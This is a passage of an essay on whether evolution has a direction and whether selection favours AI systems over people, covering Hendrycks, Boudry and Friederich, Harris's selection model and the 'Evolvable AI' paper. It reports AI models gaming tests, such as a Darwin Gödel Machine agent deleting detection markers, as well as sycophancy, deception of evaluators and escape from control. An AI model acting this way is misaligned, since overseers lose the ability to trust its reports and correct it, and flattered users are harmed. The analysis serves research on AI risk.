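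d²*S*/d*t*² ≥ 0.

The first derivative shows whether entropy is rising, and the second shows whether the rise is getting faster. Lineweaver compares them to the speed and acceleration of a bicycle. A cyclist can keep moving forward while speeding up or braking. A dying campfire still produces entropy, but less each minute, so it obeys the second law but goes against the hypothesis.

Lineweaver, an astrophysicist, then checks the hypothesis against the history of the universe and finds that it fails. Entropy rose fastest in the first tiny fraction of a second. It rose next fastest between 11 and 9 billion years ago, when giant black holes were forming at the highest rate. Entropy production rises and falls with the supply of free energy (energy that can do work), which will eventually run out.

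He therefore narrows the hypothesis to living things. A hurricane dissipates when it loses its supply of warm water, but organisms can store energy and evolve ways, such as photosynthesis, to reach sources that nothing else was using. He concedes that free energy limits even this trend, and that the limits are hard to predict because they depend on what happens to evolve. Life also hastens the final shortage by using up energy.

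The narrower version is plausible, but natural selection already predicts much of it, since an organism that can digest something new has more to eat. Lineweaver thinks his hypothesis also explains why some lineages become more complex while many more become simple parasites, because both find ways to tap energy. That breadth is a strength, but if the hypothesis fits both outcomes, it can't predict which one will happen.

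Lineweaver proposes an experiment to test the hypothesis separately from natural selection. Bacteria that can digest only glucose would live in a broth of glucose, sucrose and lactose, always with more glucose than they needed. If they still evolved to use the other sugars, he would count that as a tendency towards greater entropy production without selection.

Plentiful glucose doesn't remove selection, because selection does not require scarcity, as Lewontin stressed. The experiment would have to show that using the new sugars gave no selective advantage. Even when selection favours using a new food, the ability can take tens of thousands of generations to evolve, as it did with citrate in Lenski's experiment. A tendency that works without selection would presumably take even longer.

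Chaisson also considers energy central, but he sees no sign in his data of a principle that maximises or minimises entropy, and he thinks entropy production is too hard to measure.

Lineweaver writes that if life has a purpose, it is to produce entropy, and he endorses the slogan that food has produced us to eat it. This does not follow from his hypothesis. Hearts make a thumping noise, but that is not their purpose. Organisms likewise produce entropy whenever they do anything, including things that kill them.

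### The law of increasing functional information

According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the mineralogist Robert Hazen thought the line between life and non-life was a distraction, and that there must be "something that's driving this process" towards complexity in both. He expressed this idea using functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak had introduced in 2003. It measures how rare it is for a system's parts to be arranged in a way that does a given job well.

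If *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a function at least as well as the one in question, the functional information in bits is

*I* = −log₂ *F*.

A chain of four links, each made of one of four chemical units, as in RNA, can take 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms. If 64 of them stick to some target at least weakly, eight at least fairly well, and one best of all, then a weak chain has −log₂(64/256) = 2 bits of functional information, a fairly good one has 5, and the best has 8. If chemists repeatedly keep the stickiest chains and copy them with small errors, the typical chain may rise from 2 bits to 8.

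Hazen and Szostak tried something similar in 2007 with computer programs that mutated and evolved to carry out calculations. The programs' functional information also rose, though experimenters decide which calculations to reward in such simulations.

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Hazen and colleagues proposed as a law of nature that a system's functional information "will increase over time when subjected to selection for function(s)". They use "selection" broadly and give three sources of it. Some things, such as many minerals, last because they are stable. Others, such as wildfires and cells, last by taking in energy. The third source is novelty, and Wong gives the example of feathers, which later proved useful for flight.

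Much of this law is true almost by definition. If selection keeps the arrangements that do something well, better arrangements will usually become more common. This doesn't always happen, because how well one arrangement does can depend on the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Critics have also objected that the measure depends on the function chosen. Extremely few arrangements of a smartphone's atoms can make calls, so the phone has high functional information for that function. Almost any arrangement of the same atoms could hold down paper, so for that function the phone has close to zero bits. Tapeworms' ancestors lost functional information for digesting food when they lost their gut, but may have gained some for living inside other animals.

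Wong and colleagues could reasonably reply that the function that matters is whatever keeps the system going. But that function differs from system to system, so there is still no common scale for comparing a computer with a bacterium. It is also hard to count how many possible configurations perform a given function. A protein made of 100 units, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, which is too many to test individually. Chemists can estimate the fraction that perform a simple function by testing random samples, but this approach is hopeless for a whole cell. The law is therefore easiest to test where an experimenter has already fixed the function.

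### Goals without intentions

In 2023, McShea asked what it would mean for a trend to have a goal. He argued that most large evolutionary trends, if they really happened, were goal-directed to some degree, though nothing intended them.

McShea looked for the two signs in the behavioural definition of goal-directedness, recovery from disturbances and success from different starting points. A sea turtle swimming back to the beach where it hatched shows both. Its brain is essential, but the information about which way to swim comes from the Earth's magnetic field, which surrounds the turtle and is much larger. McShea calls any large structure that surrounds and guides something in this way a field, and he thinks all known goal-directed systems have one.

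For an evolving lineage, the field is the environment in which selection takes place. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra, where they probably had no predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When Aldabra emerged again, the same species flew in from Madagascar and its descendants became flightless too. The conditions on the island guided both lineages, so the explanation needs neither foresight nor a cause in the future.

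McShea's theory is broader than the usual idea of teleonomy, which covers only organisms and their behaviour. It may be too broad, since McShea accepts that even a ball in a bowl, with gravity as its field, is slightly goal-directed. A passive trend also counts if its lower limit is physical, such as the smallest size at which a bird can survive. Gould's drunkard would therefore have a goal, because the bar wall is physical. A trend doesn't count if its limit is purely mathematical, such as the rule that no animal can have fewer than one type of cell.

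This begins to look like a new vocabulary for familiar facts, and McShea accepts that, for natural selection, his theory is a restatement. He also recognises that some readers will see the ball in the bowl as a reason to reject it. But the theory lets him compare evolution with turtles and torpedoes by measuring, for example, how reliably each returns to its course. Chance is hard to rule out, however. The number of species has recovered after mass extinctions, but it is unclear how many recoveries would show that something was guiding them.

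A goal in McShea's sense doesn't have to be reached. He stresses that neither mammals nor people were inevitable, and that a trend towards intelligence could as easily lead to something like an octopus as a person. Goals can also disappear. If rats had reached Aldabra early enough, flightlessness might have been fatal to the rails, and selection would have guided them elsewhere. On this account, evolution has as many goals as there are environments, but no overall destination.

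### Nagel's purposive laws

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wanted a stronger kind of purpose. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he argued roughly as follows:

1. A complete physical description of a brain leaves out what it is like to be the person whose brain it is.
2. A purely physical account of evolution could therefore explain how brains arose, but not why they are conscious.
3. Consciousness and reason are such important features of the world that a good theory should make their appearance likely, and not a fluke.
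4. Nagel, an atheist, did not want to explain them by a designer, so he suggested that some laws of nature may favour the paths that lead to them.

These purposive laws could make a difference only if ordinary physics did not fix every event. Suppose a chemical reaction has two outcomes that physics makes equally likely, and only one leads towards life. A purposive law might raise the probability of that outcome to 51 per cent. In 10,000 trials, it would then occur about 100 times more than expected from physics alone. That is twice the typical variation due to chance, so an experimenter could begin to notice the bias. Nagel's proposal could become testable, but he did not say which events to examine or how large the bias would be, and nobody has found one.

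The philosopher Elliott Sober rejected the third step. An event can be very improbable and still have a good explanation. Every lottery winner was unlikely to win, but explaining the win doesn't require a law that favours that person. Natural selection could explain how minds evolved without making it likely that they would.

Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg replied that Nagel was attacking a view few people hold, namely that all the sciences can be reduced to physics. Biologists don't need that view to explain evolution, so refuting it would not undermine their explanations.

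The biologist H. Allen Orr was more sympathetic to Nagel about consciousness but saw no sign of a purpose in the history of life. Bacteria, fungi and plants have no minds as far as anyone knows, and they outnumber and outweigh the animals that have them. Orr concluded that if nature has goals, it seems to have many, with consciousness fairly low on the list. Nagel's defenders can answer that the laws need only produce minds somewhere, not everywhere. This reply is fair, but it makes the laws harder to test.

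Nagel's first step raises a serious problem that these replies do not solve, but it doesn't lead to purposive laws. The philosopher David Chalmers, who also thinks physics leaves out consciousness, has proposed basic laws that connect physical states with experiences. Those laws would explain why certain brains are conscious without making such brains more likely to evolve.

### Would a direction lead to technology?

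Machines come near the top of Chaisson's scale, which measures power per kilogram, but fighter jets score higher than people for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. A gaming processor scores higher still, at about 26,000 watts per kilogram, and would score lower if engineers found a way to do the same calculations with less power. Almost everything van Duin found above roughly 100,000 watts per kilogram explodes, so if evolution's goal were the top of this scale, a bomb would fit that goal better than a computer.

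In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson describes the rise of technology as one of many turning points in cosmic history, and not necessarily the most important. He doesn't treat machines as an end point, and he denies that people are the goal or pinnacle of the process.

Lineweaver includes technology in his account, from fire to nuclear reactors, and speculates that new energy sources could free AI from some of its limits. He also warns that a civilisation might use energy too quickly to survive. On his hypothesis, a machine matters only as another way to use free energy, like a forest or a colony of bacteria. If the universe's aim were to produce entropy, black holes would be a better candidate for its end point, since they hold more entropy than anything else.

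AI systems may come to store and process far more information than people do, but their functional information depends on which function is being measured. On McShea's theory, the field guiding technology would consist largely of what people want and can afford. Car makers build more efficient engines when fuel is expensive, and may stop doing so when it is cheap. Demand therefore gives technology a direction for as long as the demand lasts, but that direction need not be towards replacing people.

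Of these proposals, only Nagel's favours minds in particular. Conscious machines might fit his purposive laws as well as conscious animals do. But if unconscious machines replaced every conscious creature, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, that would defeat the purpose Nagel proposed.

None of the proposals implies that a new user of energy must displace the old ones. The Earth receives about 6,500 times as much energy in sunlight as human industry and transport use. If that use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 440 years to equal the sunlight, though the waste heat would cause problems much sooner. Machines could also compete with plants for land long before then, depending on where people put them.

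## Does natural selection favour AI systems over people? The dispute from 2023 to 2026

A law of nature that pushed towards machines would directly support the succession argument. Nobody has found one, but competition might be enough. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that companies and armed forces will adopt whichever AI systems help them beat their rivals. He argued that the systems that spread furthest this way will probably be bad for people. Like Butler in 1863, he described this outcome in the hope of preventing it.

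### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to shape AI systems more than their designers' intentions do, because competition weakens efforts to make them safe. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will tend to act in ways that help them spread.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense. Such behaviour doesn't require ill will or awareness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers mate again sooner. Genes that promote this behaviour spread, even though the lions are unaware of them.

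By this definition, an AI system that takes over people's jobs behaves selfishly even if it has no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts systems as selfish if they help people build AI that is cleverer but less well understood. Power looms would count as selfish too, because they put weavers out of work. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selfish systems will spread, but showing that they will lie to people or resist attempts to switch them off requires a separate argument.

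Hendrycks first shows that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary because different customers want different things from them. They resemble earlier systems because developers modify existing models, reuse their designs and train new models on data that old ones produced. And some spread more than others, as happened with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft later rebuilt Edge, Internet Explorer's replacement, on Chrome's underlying technology, so Chrome's design spread even to a competitor's product.

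Being useful, seeming useful and being hard to switch off could all help an AI system to spread. A company cutting costs will keep a system that runs its payroll and drop one that nobody would miss. Hendrycks also expects systems with weak rules to beat those with strong ones. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding system can, and can also break the law when nobody is looking. That is an advantage only if customers can't tell the two apart or don't care. A bank might well pay more for the law-abiding system, since the bank would have to answer for any crimes its system committed.

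The strength of selection depends on how quickly the systems change, how many kinds there are and how hard their owners compete. Hendrycks imagines several generations of AI systems passing within minutes. Training a new leading model still takes months.

Even strong selection among AI systems would not by itself favour them over people. Hendrycks compares companies that keep human staff to a clothing company that insists on hand looms and soon loses its business to rivals. But power looms took weavers' jobs without reducing the human population. Hendrycks's argument that AI could displace people, as well as take their jobs, depends on people losing control. Once AI systems make the important decisions, people could end up like gorillas, which are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with the goals of humans, who are cleverer but have no particular wish to harm them.

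### Why AI systems might not cooperate with people

Selection also produces cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to neighbours that have failed to feed. Hendrycks considers whether the usual causes of cooperation would work between AI systems and people. An animal can gain by helping if the other returns the favour or if a good reputation brings help from elsewhere, but both depend on the other side having something to offer. People cooperate with each other but seldom with ravens, and Hendrycks expects AI systems that far surpass people to have as little reason to cooperate with people.

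Animals also help their relatives. A gene for doing so can spread if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely the two are related. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the slip.) For full siblings *r* is ½, so helping pays if it does the sibling more than twice as much good as it costs. Between an AI system and a person *r* is effectively zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough.

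Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones. But this would favour cooperation between people and AI systems only if mixed groups did better than groups of AI systems alone, and Hendrycks doubts that they would once people had nothing to add. He points out that chimpanzees are kind to their own troop and vicious to others.

This argument assumes that AI systems would side with one another. Two copies of one model might count as relatives, but models from rival companies would not. If a system spreads when its owner makes money, its interests, in Hendrycks's sense, are closer to its owner's than to a competing system's. AI systems also still need people to make their chips and run their power stations, so they have a reason to return favours.

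AI systems might also become more moral as they get cleverer, as some people think humanity has over the centuries. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems act on them. For example, a system that set out to maximise total happiness might decide that digital minds could produce more of it than people could with the same space and energy.

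### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks doesn't expect any single safeguard to be enough. Developers can reward good behaviour, but rewards can backfire. He describes a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine, and was later found to be pushing children in. Tests can also fail. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, and an AI system might likewise behave well only when tested.

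He therefore also wants safeguards inside the system. Researchers could inspect its workings for signs of deception, or add an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks immoral actions. The system could also simulate a parliament in which delegates for several moral theories bargain over what to do, with each theory given seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true. Utilitarian delegates who wanted to replace people might then settle for leaving them alive and making them as happy as possible.

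A group of AI systems could also restrain any member that tried to seize power, much as groups of people restrain bullies. Hendrycks calls this safeguard an AI Leviathan, and warns that it would fail if one system were stronger than the rest combined, or if all the systems joined forces against people.

He ends by recommending more research on AI safety, no rights for AI systems for the next several decades, and international cooperation to end the competition. Ending the competition would remove the cause of the problem, but it would require roughly the kind of worldwide coordination that Bostrom thought only a singleton could provide.

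### Cowen asks for a model

Hendrycks supported his argument with examples instead of equations. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He argued that biology and economics are both full of formal models, and that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, ought to have one.

Cowen wanted any such model to include people's preferences and their use of contracts. People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and most people don't look for ruthlessness in an assistant. An employer who cannot watch an employee can pay by results, and if the employee doesn't mind risk, this can work as well as perfect supervision. A restaurant's owner, for example, could rent it to the chef for a fixed sum and let the chef keep the profit. An employee who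 dislikes risk would shirk a little even under the best available contract. If AI systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them.

The point about contracts applies only to systems that want payment and cannot take it themselves, and Hendrycks was mainly worried about systems that could take it. Cowen's point about pleasing people is harder to answer, and much of the later dispute is about what follows from it.

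### Dogs instead of lions

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop a similar objection from biology. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that we can infer much from this about what the systems will be like.

They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, whose dimensions are features that make a population's evolution more or less Darwinian. One is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, since small steps can't lead to a better design if every small step is fatal. A third is how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. Wolves score highly on all three. Other cases are marginal. Empires take territory from their neighbours but don't have offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

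AI systems seem to develop very differently from wolves. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so the systems' lines of descent mix. Engineers can also make large changes to a system at once, whereas wolves change through many small variations. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight choose which systems to develop and release. They think this would matter even if the variations were random.

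They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. But Hendrycks's evidence that selection makes creatures selfish comes from animals that nobody bred, such as lions and cuckoos.

Boudry and Friederich argue that dogs are a better comparison. Dogs vary, they inherit traits, and some leave more offspring than others, but people have bred most of them to be friendly. Owners usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't breed from it. Domestication here means that people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders have wanted fighting dogs, and armies may want deadly AI.

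Boudry (2025) adds in *The Selfish Machine* that domestication has never fully removed an animal's will to live. Cattle still kick when people try to slaughter them. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so Boudry thinks they could lack this instinct. That may be too optimistic about language models, which learn from text written by people, most of whom wanted to live.

Hendrycks anticipated some of this in an appendix, where he argued that breeders' choices make little difference if competition dictates them, and that nearly all industrial AI development can therefore count as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that the difference between breeding and natural selection matters a great deal for predicting traits, and the example of dogs supports them. But Hendrycks is right that we also need to know what pressures the breeder is under.

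### Can a selected system fool its breeder?

An AI system might hide its selfishness because it realises that people would otherwise reject it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to want to do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They accept that selection could gradually make systems more deceptive over many generations if developers never noticed and responded, but they know of no good reason to expect this to happen.

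Developers who remove every AI system they catch misbehaving could select for misbehaviour that is harder to catch. Something similar happened with barnyard grass in some Asian rice fields, which has come to look like young rice because farmers pulled up the plants they could recognise as weeds. The grass didn't have to intend this, because variation in its appearance was enough. The comparison isn't exact, since weeds spread their own seed and AI systems mostly can't copy themselves. But developers do copy the models that pass their tests, so a hidden fault can spread.

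Boudry and Friederich also accept that people don't fully understand how AI systems work, but they point out that the same was true of plants and animals for most of the history of breeding. New varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous, yet breeders who knew nothing about genes still produced tame dogs. However, an AI system, unlike a potato, may behave differently when someone is testing it.

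Boudry and Friederich make a larger concession, that they would expect Hendrycks's fears to come true if AI systems reproduced without supervision, copying themselves as computer viruses do, and varied and competed for computing power or money. They call this "going feral". It could happen by accident or because someone arranged it, for example to breed the perfect robot soldier. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry likewise calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, in computers as well as in living things.

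They add that intelligent systems that had escaped human control might plan their own evolution and avoid blind selection. One system in sole charge could perhaps do that. But if there were many, each could plan carefully and still be subject to selection, as companies are. Those that planned for growth would eventually outnumber the others.

According to Boudry, the collaboration left Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AI, though still worried about other dangers, and led Boudry himself to take the evolutionary dangers more seriously. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes an exchange with three biologists and AI researchers who still think AI could evolve dangerously.

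### Do buyers select as breeders do?

The comparison with dogs works best if one breeder chooses the overall outcome. In a market, many buyers choose separately and nobody chooses the overall outcome. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technology safer. Passengers want to survive their flights, so airlines compete on safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, though mainly because public fear of radiation led to strict regulation.

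Aviation customers are on board when something goes wrong, but buyers have less reason to care about harm to other people. Suppose one AI model saves each company $100 a day but does $30 of damage a day to people outside the company, while a second saves $90 and does no such damage. Each company gains more from the first model, although the second is better for everyone overall, with a net benefit of $90 instead of $70. Something similar happened with leaded petrol. Motorists bought it for decades because engines ran better on it, while everyone breathed the lead, and governments had to end its use.

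Buyers can also select for traits that are bad for them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a "survival of the most addictive", in which companies copy whatever keeps people using a product. Even professional breeders overlook side effects. They bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many now struggle to breathe.

On competition between countries, Boudry argues that no government wants AI that might turn on its makers, however hostile it is to other countries. That is surely true, but a government might still accept the risk. Hendrycks imagines a war in which leaders believe that giving AI systems more power brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, while refusing means certain defeat. They may well take the chance. If both sides do so and the risks are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one loses control, and neither side has gained an advantage.

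So markets select against some dangerous traits, especially those that quickly and visibly hurt the buyer. They are much less reliable when the harm comes later, falls on others or is hidden from the buyer. Regulation can correct for this, as it did with petrol, but then the argument for domestication depends on the regulators.

### Usefulness and flattery

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen is more confident than Boudry and Friederich that selection will not make AI selfish. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he points out that organisms must find food and avoid danger to survive, so selection has given them drives to do both. A language model does nothing to keep its data centre running. Users choose it because it satisfies them, which Heylighen thinks makes it submissive or even sycophantic, the opposite of selfish.

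Heylighen sees a different danger in this, that a chatbot which agrees with everything can make a disturbed person worse. Chatbots have encouraged some users further into psychosis or towards suicide.

Heylighen argues from other people's work and did not measure how selection changes AI systems, but there is evidence about flattery. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The models that companies train to predict people's preferences also sometimes rated the flattering answer higher. In April 2025 OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The model began to praise terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

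The ratings had apparently helped to select for flattery, and OpenAI then selected against it, as a breeder would. But it could act quickly because the flattery was ridiculous and many users complained. Milder flattery would have been harder to notice and might have kept customers happy.

An answer can therefore win approval without being useful. Someone who asks about a bad business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, rate the answer highly and lose a lot of money a year later. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that training on human approval would reward such flattery. It is selfish in his sense of the word because it helps the model spread while harming the user. Heylighen and Hendrycks expect some of the same behaviour but describe it in opposite terms. They disagree more seriously about whether such systems would also seek power, and flattery is weak evidence that they would.

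### Harris's tree of designs

In April 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published the kind of model Cowen had asked for. Harris starts with the "survival of the flattest" in organisms, an effect in which mutation lets a population on a broad fitness peak outcompete one on a higher but narrower peak.

The effect is larger with two traits than with one, because offspring can miss the top in either. The growth factor for two traits is

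λ = 2*f* / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)),

where *f* is the height of the hill and ν is again the squared ratio of the mutations' scatter to the hill's width. A hill of height 2 with ν = 1 gives 4/5.24, or 0.76, so its population shrinks by about a quarter each generation. A hill of height 1.5 with ν = 0.01 gives 3/2.21, or 1.36, so its population grows by more than a third. With nine such traits, even the population on the broad hill would shrink.

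Harris doesn't apply this formula to AI, because the formula assumes small, random mutations that later mutations can reverse. An AI system that designs its successor may deliberately change nearly everything at once. But an AI design's long-run success also depends on what its descendants are like, as well as on how it performs now.

His model of AI therefore replaces the hills with an endlessly branching tree, in which each point is a possible program:

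1. A program *m* designs a successor, which is program *n* with probability *Qₙₘ*. People don't control these probabilities.
2. People decide how much computing power to give to each program's descendants. This amount is the program's fitness, *fₘ*.
3. If *yₘ* is the amount of program *m* in one generation, the amount of program *n* in the next is the sum of *Qₙₘfₘyₘ* over all its possible parents.
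4. The process repeats with the new programs and never returns to an old one. Even a copy counts as a new point on the tree.

The tree can be endless because there are so many possible programs. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

Suppose people start with equal amounts of two programs. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

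| Generation | A's descendants | B's descendants | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 0.6% |

A was the better program, but B was better at designing programs, and its descendants took over. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of a program's descendants. If *Z*(*t*) is their total after *t* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*t*)^(1/*t*). It is 1 for A and 2 for B. For lineages whose growth factor never settles, Harris uses upper and lower limits.

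A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because everything the descendant produces also belongs to the ancestor's lineage. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and two possible successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Each of those also has one better and one worse successor, but the change in fitness halves every time. A lineage that improves at every step approaches a fitness of 2. A single worse successor gives all its descendants a lower limit, so their share eventually becomes negligible.

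### Why fitness need not rise

People in Harris's model can allocate computing power however they like, but only among existing programs. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, because there is never a better alternative to choose.

An intelligent system could design something worse by mistake. Harris notes that a temporary step down might also be necessary for a later improvement.

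Copying can prevent the decline, depending on what gets copied. Suppose every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, which it could do by proposing its own code. Harris proves that the long-run geometric mean of fitness then cannot fall below η times the highest fitness any program can reach. That limit may be low. If a program with a fitness of 2 copies itself 10 per cent of the time and its other designs all fail, its line has a growth factor of only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, because the copies inherit the same failure rate.

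Harris's stronger condition is that every program has some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy, which will only ever copy itself. The locked copies of a program with a fitness of 2 have a growth factor of 2, because none of their computing power goes to failed designs. If such copies make up a tenth of a population in which all other lines have a growth factor of 1.5, they will make up about two thirds of it after ten generations and about 97 per cent after twenty.

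Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, locking makes average fitness approach the highest level that any program in the tree can reach. But almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies, which no longer design anything new. Without an upper limit, a large share of the programs may continue to have low fitness, even if the average sometimes becomes enormous.

High average fitness would not guarantee safety either, even if people allocated computing power wisely. If 99.999 per cent of a million running systems were harmless, ten would still be harmful. The theorem is reassuring only if those ten could do limited harm.

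### Selection for deception

Harris then supposes that a system can earn computing power in two ways, through real ability and by deceiving the people who judge it. Its fitness is the sum

*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D,

where *f*_C comes from capability and *f*_D from deception. The two traits pass to successors independently, so deceptive systems are neither better nor worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. If the conditions about locking and an upper limit also hold, average fitness can approach its maximum only if both parts do. Selection therefore produces systems that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

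Suppose, for illustration, that an honest system has a fitness of 5 from its ability, and an equally able deceptive system gains another 3 from deception. The deceptive type grows 8/5, or 1.6, times as fast. Even if it starts as one in a million, it will make up half of the population after about 30 generations. If deception adds only 0.05, this takes about 1,400 generations.

Harris doesn't include a penalty for getting caught, but one is easy to add. If people detect and delete a share *p* of the deceptive systems in each generation, deceptive systems earn on average 8(1 − *p*) for every 5 that honest systems earn. Deception becomes a disadvantage once *p* exceeds 37.5 per cent, so Boudry and Friederich's breeders might succeed if they catch enough of the deceptive systems. But the deceptive systems they miss will be the ones that leave descendants, so *p* may not stay high.

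Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined calculation, instead of human judgement. Systems could still exploit loopholes in the tests, but they would gain nothing from deceiving a person. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has an objective test of whether a research plan is wise or advice is honest. Scores can also mislead, as when models in Epoch AI's experiment repeated almost identical training runs until one did well by chance.

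Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. The AI systems don't communicate, form alliances or change their designs in response to people or each other. They also can't combine parts of different programs, though engineers do this routinely. Each program has a fixed fitness, so the model excludes situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where one type's success depends on how common the others are. The theorems describe what happens eventually, which could mean after a few generations or a few million.

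The model meets Cowen's first request better than his second. It includes people rewarding the systems that please them and shows how that can go wrong, but it doesn't include contracts. It also can't show whether AI systems would displace people, because the people in it always decide who gets the computing power.

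## Replacement by machines or union with them: evolvable AI, 2023–2026

In Harris's model, people always decide which AI systems get computing power. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels asked what would happen if people lost control of that decision. Their paper "Evolvable AI", in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), warns of a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry, who founded the theory of such transitions with Maynard Smith, said AI might replace people or at least dominate them. The biologist Paul Rainey thinks people and AI could instead become parts of a single reproducing unit. Preston Estep, of the Mind First Foundation in Massachusetts, thinks people may hand control to machines without the machines ever trying to take it.

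### Breeders and ecosystems

According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library, AI is evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. A component might be an agent's written instructions or an adapter, a small file that changes how a large model behaves.

In what the paper calls the breeder scenario, people choose which variants to copy, as programmers have done for decades. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives the example of AutoML-Zero, which started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning. In the ecosystem scenario, programs copy themselves and compete for memory, computing time or money without anyone selecting them, and whatever helps them spread becomes common.

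The ecologist Tom Ray built a small ecosystem of this kind, called Tierra, more than thirty years ago. Short programs copied themselves inside a computer, and Ray did not reward any particular behaviour. Some programs soon evolved into parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, other programs exploited the parasites, and cheats invaded groups that cooperated. So selfishness can evolve in software without anyone wanting it. But Tierra eventually stopped producing much that was new, and its programs could not run anywhere else.

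Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the breeder scenario is less dangerous, but not safe. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers who select AI for its ability to plan, write programs and persuade people are selecting for the abilities it would need to escape their control.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is one of the systems that the three think are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. It keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on coding problems. An agent that programs better may also be better at rewriting itself. Boudry correctly objects that this is breeding, because people still set the tests, but breeding can produce results that the breeders don't want. When Zhang's team tried to stop the agents from making up test results,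 one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the team used to detect the problem.

### Inheriting what a system has learned

Evolving AI could also change faster than organisms do because it could inherit acquired traits, whereas a bird that learns to open milk bottles can't pass the skill on through its genes. An agent that works out how to deal with a faulty database can save a note about it, and every copy can start with that note. Developers can also merge two models, combining some of what each has learned.

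AI systems could borrow code as well. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. A language model might predict which function it needed to survive and then look for a program that performed it. Suppose survival requires two new functions, neither of which helps without the other, and each arises by chance in one copy in a million. Only one copy in a trillion will have both. A system that could identify the missing functions might find both in a public library of code in an afternoon.

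This is a good reason to expect rapid change, but it weakens the comparison with Tierra and bacteria, whose selfish traits came from blind variation and many rounds of selection. A system that improves by design may change as much in far fewer rounds, so selection has less opportunity to make it selfish.

### Danger without human-level intelligence

Most debate about AI risk concerns the point at which AI matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this threshold arbitrary. They think a more important one may be when AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity, which could happen earlier. Even a simple evolving system can manipulate a more complex one. The rabies virus has only five genes, but it can make a dog aggressive and so more likely to infect another animal by biting it. Language models can already exploit people's desire for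 affection and attention.

Rabies shows that something simple can manipulate something clever. The virus kills tens of thousands of people a year, but it doesn't dominate humans, because it has no wider control over what they do.

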